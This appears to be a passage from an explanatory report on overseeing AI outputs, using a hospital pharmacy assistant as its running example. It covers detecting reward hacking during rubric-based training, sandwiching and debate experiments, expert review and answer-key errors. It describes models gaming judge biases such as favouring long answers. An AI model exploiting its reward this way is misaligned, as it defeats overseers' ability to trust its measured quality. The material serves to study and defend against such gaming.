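The reward is a poor guide to when training should stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the reward was still at or near its highest point when training ended, but quality as measured by the stronger judges had peaked much earlier. Quality can also fall quickly, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where retrained models' appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

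The published monitoring methods rely on AI judges, so the expert times below are estimates based on the pharmacists' pace. They assume a run of 300 steps.

| Check | When | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger judge from another company rescores answers to 300 questions kept out of training | Every 25 steps | None |
| The same judge applies four criteria that training never uses | Every 25 steps | 2 hours, once, to write and test them |
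| A pharmacist reads ten answers with verdicts on which the two judges disagree | When the gap between the judges grows | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Pharmacists compare ten pairs of answers from before and after training, without knowing which is which | Step 50 | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Pharmacists compare 30 such pairs | Steps 150 and 300 | 6.5 hours each time |

The whole plan takes about 19 hours. After the 70 comparisons used to build and test the reward, the pharmacists have less than three hours left, which is enough for the check at step 50. The group should find more expert time before starting a long run.

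*Rubric Dropout* tracks four numbers: the second judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, the share of criteria passed by the training judge that the second judge rejects, and the training reward. The training reward shows whether a defence against reward hacking has merely slowed learning.

The criteria kept out of training should cover faults that the reward misses. The pharmacists could ask whether the urgent action comes in the first two sentences, or whether every warning applies to the patient. If the engineer later adds one of these criteria to the reward, the pharmacists have to write a replacement.

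In the blind comparisons, the pharmacists should see answers at their natural length. Matching lengths, as recommended earlier for choosing between two versions, would hide excess length, which is one of the most common faults. But experts can favour long answers too, so the engineer should track average length and ask the pharmacists which answer they would want a ward to follow at night.

The hospital should set its stopping rule before training begins. One option is to stop if the reward has risen but the pharmacists prefer the current model in fewer than half of the pairs. Ten pairs are enough to catch a large reversal. If the pharmacists preferred the original answers as often as Mahmoud and colleagues' AI judges did (78.4%), the rule would miss the reversal only about 4% of the time. With 30 pairs, if the pharmacists preferred the original answers 65% of the time, the rule would miss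 this milder reversal in 6.5% of cases. If they instead preferred the current model's answers 65% of the time, the rule would wrongly stop training in 3% of cases.

If the two versions are equally good, this rule will let training continue more than half the time. The hospital should ask for stronger evidence before it installs the new version, such as at least 20 wins out of 30, which would happen only about 5% of the time if the versions were equal.

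Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a warning signal that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. When that likelihood stops rising relative to the likelihood with the rubric, the model has probably learned what it can. The signal peaked within 100 training steps of the best score from the stronger judges. But it only measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it wouldn't reveal gaps in the rubric.

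*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test such alarms. The researchers give a judge known biases so they can see when a model starts to exploit them, and they have explored using an AI agent to find that moment in the training logs. The hospital could try this on a small scale by training a model briefly with a judge that favours long answers and checking whether its monitoring detects when the model starts to exploit that bias.

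When the rule stops a run, the engineer should return to the last version that passed the checks and look for the cause. If the second judge rejects many criteria that the training judge passed, the training judge needs clearer instructions or a stronger model. If the judges agree but the pharmacists prefer the old answers, the rubric is probably missing a fault or letting minor points make up for a serious fault. A pharmacist can usually name that fault after reading a few of the losing answers. The next run needs new pairs for its blind comparisons.

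## Judging work that the available experts cannot check directly

Every check so far relies on a pharmacist who can tell good advice from bad. Suppose the hospital group starts using its assistant for children with intestinal transplants but cannot hire a pharmacist who treats such patients. Or suppose the assistant analyses ten years of blood tests and proposes a new formula for tacrolimus doses, backed by 200 pages of statistics that the pharmacists have neither the time nor the training to check.

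In the children's case, the right expert exists somewhere and might give the group a few hours, while perhaps nobody can check the whole formula in the time available. In both cases the group has to rely on people who can judge only part of the work, and it needs to know how often they are wrong.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is an experiment that tests whether non-experts can get reliable work out of a model that is more capable than they are. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first test. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then work with the model using any method they like, but without help from experts or even existing texts by experts. At the end, experts score the result. If a method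 lets non-experts come close to the experts' performance, there is some reason to trust it where no expert is available.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design. Their participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which wouldn't be possible in real use. Five people answered specialised exam questions, and five others had five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words.

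| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The figures exclude one person from each group who beat the model without help. On the exam questions, help raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, slightly more than it raised their accuracy. When the group's combined confidence was at its 99% maximum, its answers were right only 81% of the time.

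These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the model is from 2022 and later work casts doubt on the explanation for the method's success. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on exam questions when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answers on everything else. That approach works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so it should help less as models improve.

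### Help that adds confidence but not accuracy

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In the first experiment, 192 people talked to a GPT-3.5 model about four questions each. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting every answer the model gave when asked directly. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, which didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. They did do better than the other half on questions the model got wrong, but this result comes from an unplanned analysis and needs repeating.

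In the second, 106 freelancers read a GPT-4 model's answer to each of 48 questions and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Those with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten people who did the research without any AI help also got 73%. After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer didn't prevent this. They probably counted each confirmed detail as support for the conclusion.

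Debate is meant to help people judge answers they cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI adviser, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer, left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

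This is encouraging, but with only two options, guessing would give 50%. Merely making people unsure of their mistaken beliefs would have produced more than half of the 16-point gain. The comparison is also easy, because a real assistant isn't wrong half the time. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any such method had beaten an adviser free to argue for the answer it believed.

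Carro and colleagues got better results by combining several people's verdicts. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time after a debate, up from 45.8% before it. Discussion among the judges didn't help further, perhaps because they had no expertise to share. This differs from the adjudication among retina specialists described earlier. AI models were less consistent judges than people. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

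The hospital can run a small sandwiching test before it relies on its own pharmacists to judge answers about children. A specialist at a children's transplant centre judges 30 answers, which takes five hours, and the group keeps her verdicts hidden. The pharmacists judge the same answers, first alone and then with AI help. The engineer compares both sets of verdicts, and the AI's own, with the specialist's. If the pharmacists with help do no better than the AI alone, their approval adds nothing. If they match the specialist on 24 of the 30, their true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 63% to 90%, so the test can reveal only a large failure.

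### Parts that a neighbouring expert can check

The hospital could also divide an answer into parts and give each part to someone who can judge it. If the answer is about a child with an intestinal transplant, a transplant pharmacist can check the drug interaction, a kidney pharmacist can check the adjustment for kidney function, and a children's nurse can check whether the drug comes as a liquid.

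Checking each part separately leaves the combination unchecked. One pharmacist might approve a lower dose for a child because of a drug interaction, and another might approve a lower dose because of the child's kidneys, while no one notices that the two cuts together leave the child with too little of the drug. Small errors also compound. If an analysis has ten steps and each approved step is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are right only about 74% of the time.

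Dividing the work well takes expertise too. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 professionals, found that experts more often broke tasks down and reviewed the AI's output critically, while novices more often copied it or checked it only superficially. The specialist who can spare the hospital five hours could use part of that time to list the parts of a good answer and how they affect one another.

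Sometimes a neighbouring expert can't say which answer is right but can rule one out. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from such judgements. If an expert correctly rules out one of the wrong options at random, the correction works out as:

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of questions on which she rules out the model's choice)

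K is the number of options. With four options, she has a one in three chance of ruling out the model's choice when it is wrong, and no chance when it is right. If she rules it out on 10 of 100 questions, the model was probably wrong on about 30, so its accuracy is about 70%. The 95% margin of error is ±18 points, compared with ±9 points if she had known the right answers. She would need almost four times as many questions to get the same precision.

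The formula fails if the expert rules out whichever option is most obviously wrong. A capable model rarely chooses that option, so the formula would overestimate the model's accuracy. The engineer can reduce this problem by picking an option at random and asking the expert whether it is definitely wrong.

### Proofs, tests and outcomes

In mathematics, a computer can check an argument that no available person can follow. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

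Lean can check a proof, but not whether the statement proved is the one people care about. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has assembled a test of 68 unsolved problems stated in Lean. It took 50 of the statements from an existing Google project and had AI write the other 18. They passed an initial review, but Epoch's staff say that they aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain. If a statement leaves out a condition, a model could prove something trivial and still pass.

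Executable tests have similar limits. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that its collection of open problems includes only those whose solutions a computer can verify, so that people don't have to read AI-written proofs. This makes grading practical but excludes problems that need a conventional proof. In the hospital, a program can confirm that the new formula gives the doses stated in its description, but not that those doses are safe.

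The best evidence for the formula would come from patients. The engineer could withhold the last two years of blood tests from the assistant while it develops the formula, then compare the formula's predictions with the results. This check wouldn't require a pharmacist to follow the statistics. But doctors chose the doses in the records, so the comparison can't show what would have happened to patients on the doses the formula recommends.

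A trial would answer that question more directly but cost more. The group would need about 430 patients on each method to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in dangerous tacrolimus levels from 5% to 10% of patients. A normal tacrolimus level wouldn't rule out other harm, and staff who override bad doses would make the formula look safer than it is.

### AI critiques

For long documents, an AI critic can point experts to likely errors, so that they spend their time on a few passages instead of 200 pages. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a report on a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, found this useful and describes AI reviews that flagged technical mistakes human reviewers had missed. But respondents complained that some AI reviews misread the papers.

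The expert therefore has to judge the criticism, which may also be outside her expertise. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers in *Nature* journals. One comment on an AI criticism was, "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." A label based on that kind of judgement records how plausible the criticism sounds, which is the same weakness that Wen and colleagues studied in hurried raters.

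Experts can also miss errors in their own field. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They changed only 17% of their own ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong, which limited both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice.

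Passages the critic doesn't flag remain unchecked. As with the AI judge, the pharmacists should record their own view first. They should also ask for the exact passage and evidence behind each criticism, and read some randomly chosen passages with no flags. Even if 60 randomly chosen claims out of 2,000 are all correct, the 3/n rule of thumb from earlier implies that about 100 others could be wrong, and the safety of the formula might depend on one of them.

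### When the answer key is wrong

Sandwiching and most other tests treat the experts' answers as correct, but difficult questions are also difficult for the people who write the answer key. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, written and vetted by experts, that typically take a researcher several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but completed a human review before releasing new scores.

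The corrected version came out on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 |

If all 147 errors had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the original set. This is the worst case, since some of the errors may have been harmless. Still, a low score on a hard test can be due to errors in the answer key as well as mistakes by the model.

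When a model disagrees with the answer key, the chance that the key is wrong depends on how reliable both are. Suppose they make independent mistakes and never give the same wrong answer. If the key is right 95% of the time and the model 60%, the key is right in 88% of their disagreements. If the key is right 85% of the time and the model 95%, the model is right in 74% of them. A team that always trusts its key will therefore penalise strong models for correct answers, but always trusting the model instead would leave the team with no way to test it.

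For a disputed item, the hospital could do the following:

1. Look for simple faults, such as different units or a question with two reasonable readings.
2. Give both answers and their reasoning to an expert who wrote neither, without saying which came from the model, and ask where they first diverge.
3. Settle that step with a calculation, a source or a test. Agreement from other AI models is weaker evidence.
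4. Correct the key if it is wrong, and remove the item if nobody can settle it.
5. Recheck a random sample of items on which the model and the key agree, to find errors they share.
6. Rescore every system with the new key and publish both versions.

Epoch kept the old version of FrontierMath available and published a list of the changes. Resolving a disagreement takes scarce expert time, but the expert only has to examine the point in dispute, which may take far less time than solving the problem.

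### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. They cover 372 groups of results, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in computer science. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Producing the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

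About 42% of the main results in this work have been formalised in Lean, according to OpenAI's repository, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that the other results may contain errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who put the share released without full verification at about 50%. The two figures may rest on different definitions. The October release was much larger and less thoroughly checked than OpenAI's August release of ten results from its Astra model, for which every proof step was verified in Lean (Quartz, 2026).

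Errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, reports that outside experts found the sign error.

Independent checking has been patchy. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the work without Lean proofs. Others who have read individual papers disagree about their quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile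 found that the ones he looked at cited other mathematicians better. None of these accounts describes a systematic independent review of the whole release.

Some manuscripts are hard to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its output described at least one prominent result as a serious hallucination. That output is a reason to look at the proof but doesn't refute it.

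How far the unformalised results can be trusted depends partly on how many problems the model attempted. Suppose, for illustration, that the model truly solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the rest. That would add 74 false solutions, so about one in five apparent solutions would be wrong. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help others judge how selective the release was.

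Human reviewers can't keep up with this rate of production. For First Proof, a test of AI on ten research problems, mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to review the answers. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Two or three referees graded each question and separated mathematical mistakes from poor citations, according to Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences. If 58% of the 722 manuscripts lack a formal proof, and two referees each spend 20 hours (a guess) on every one of those, the review would take about 16,800 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly ten people.

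Referees can use their time better by starting with the results that other manuscripts depend on, since a single sign error invalidated three manuscripts. For results with a Lean proof, they can skip the proof steps and check that the formal statement and its definitions match the claim in the paper. They could also read 30 randomly chosen unformalised results. If three had serious errors, the share of all unformalised results with serious errors would probably be between 4% and 26%. That range is wide, but it would help other mathematicians judge how cautious to be about building on the rest.
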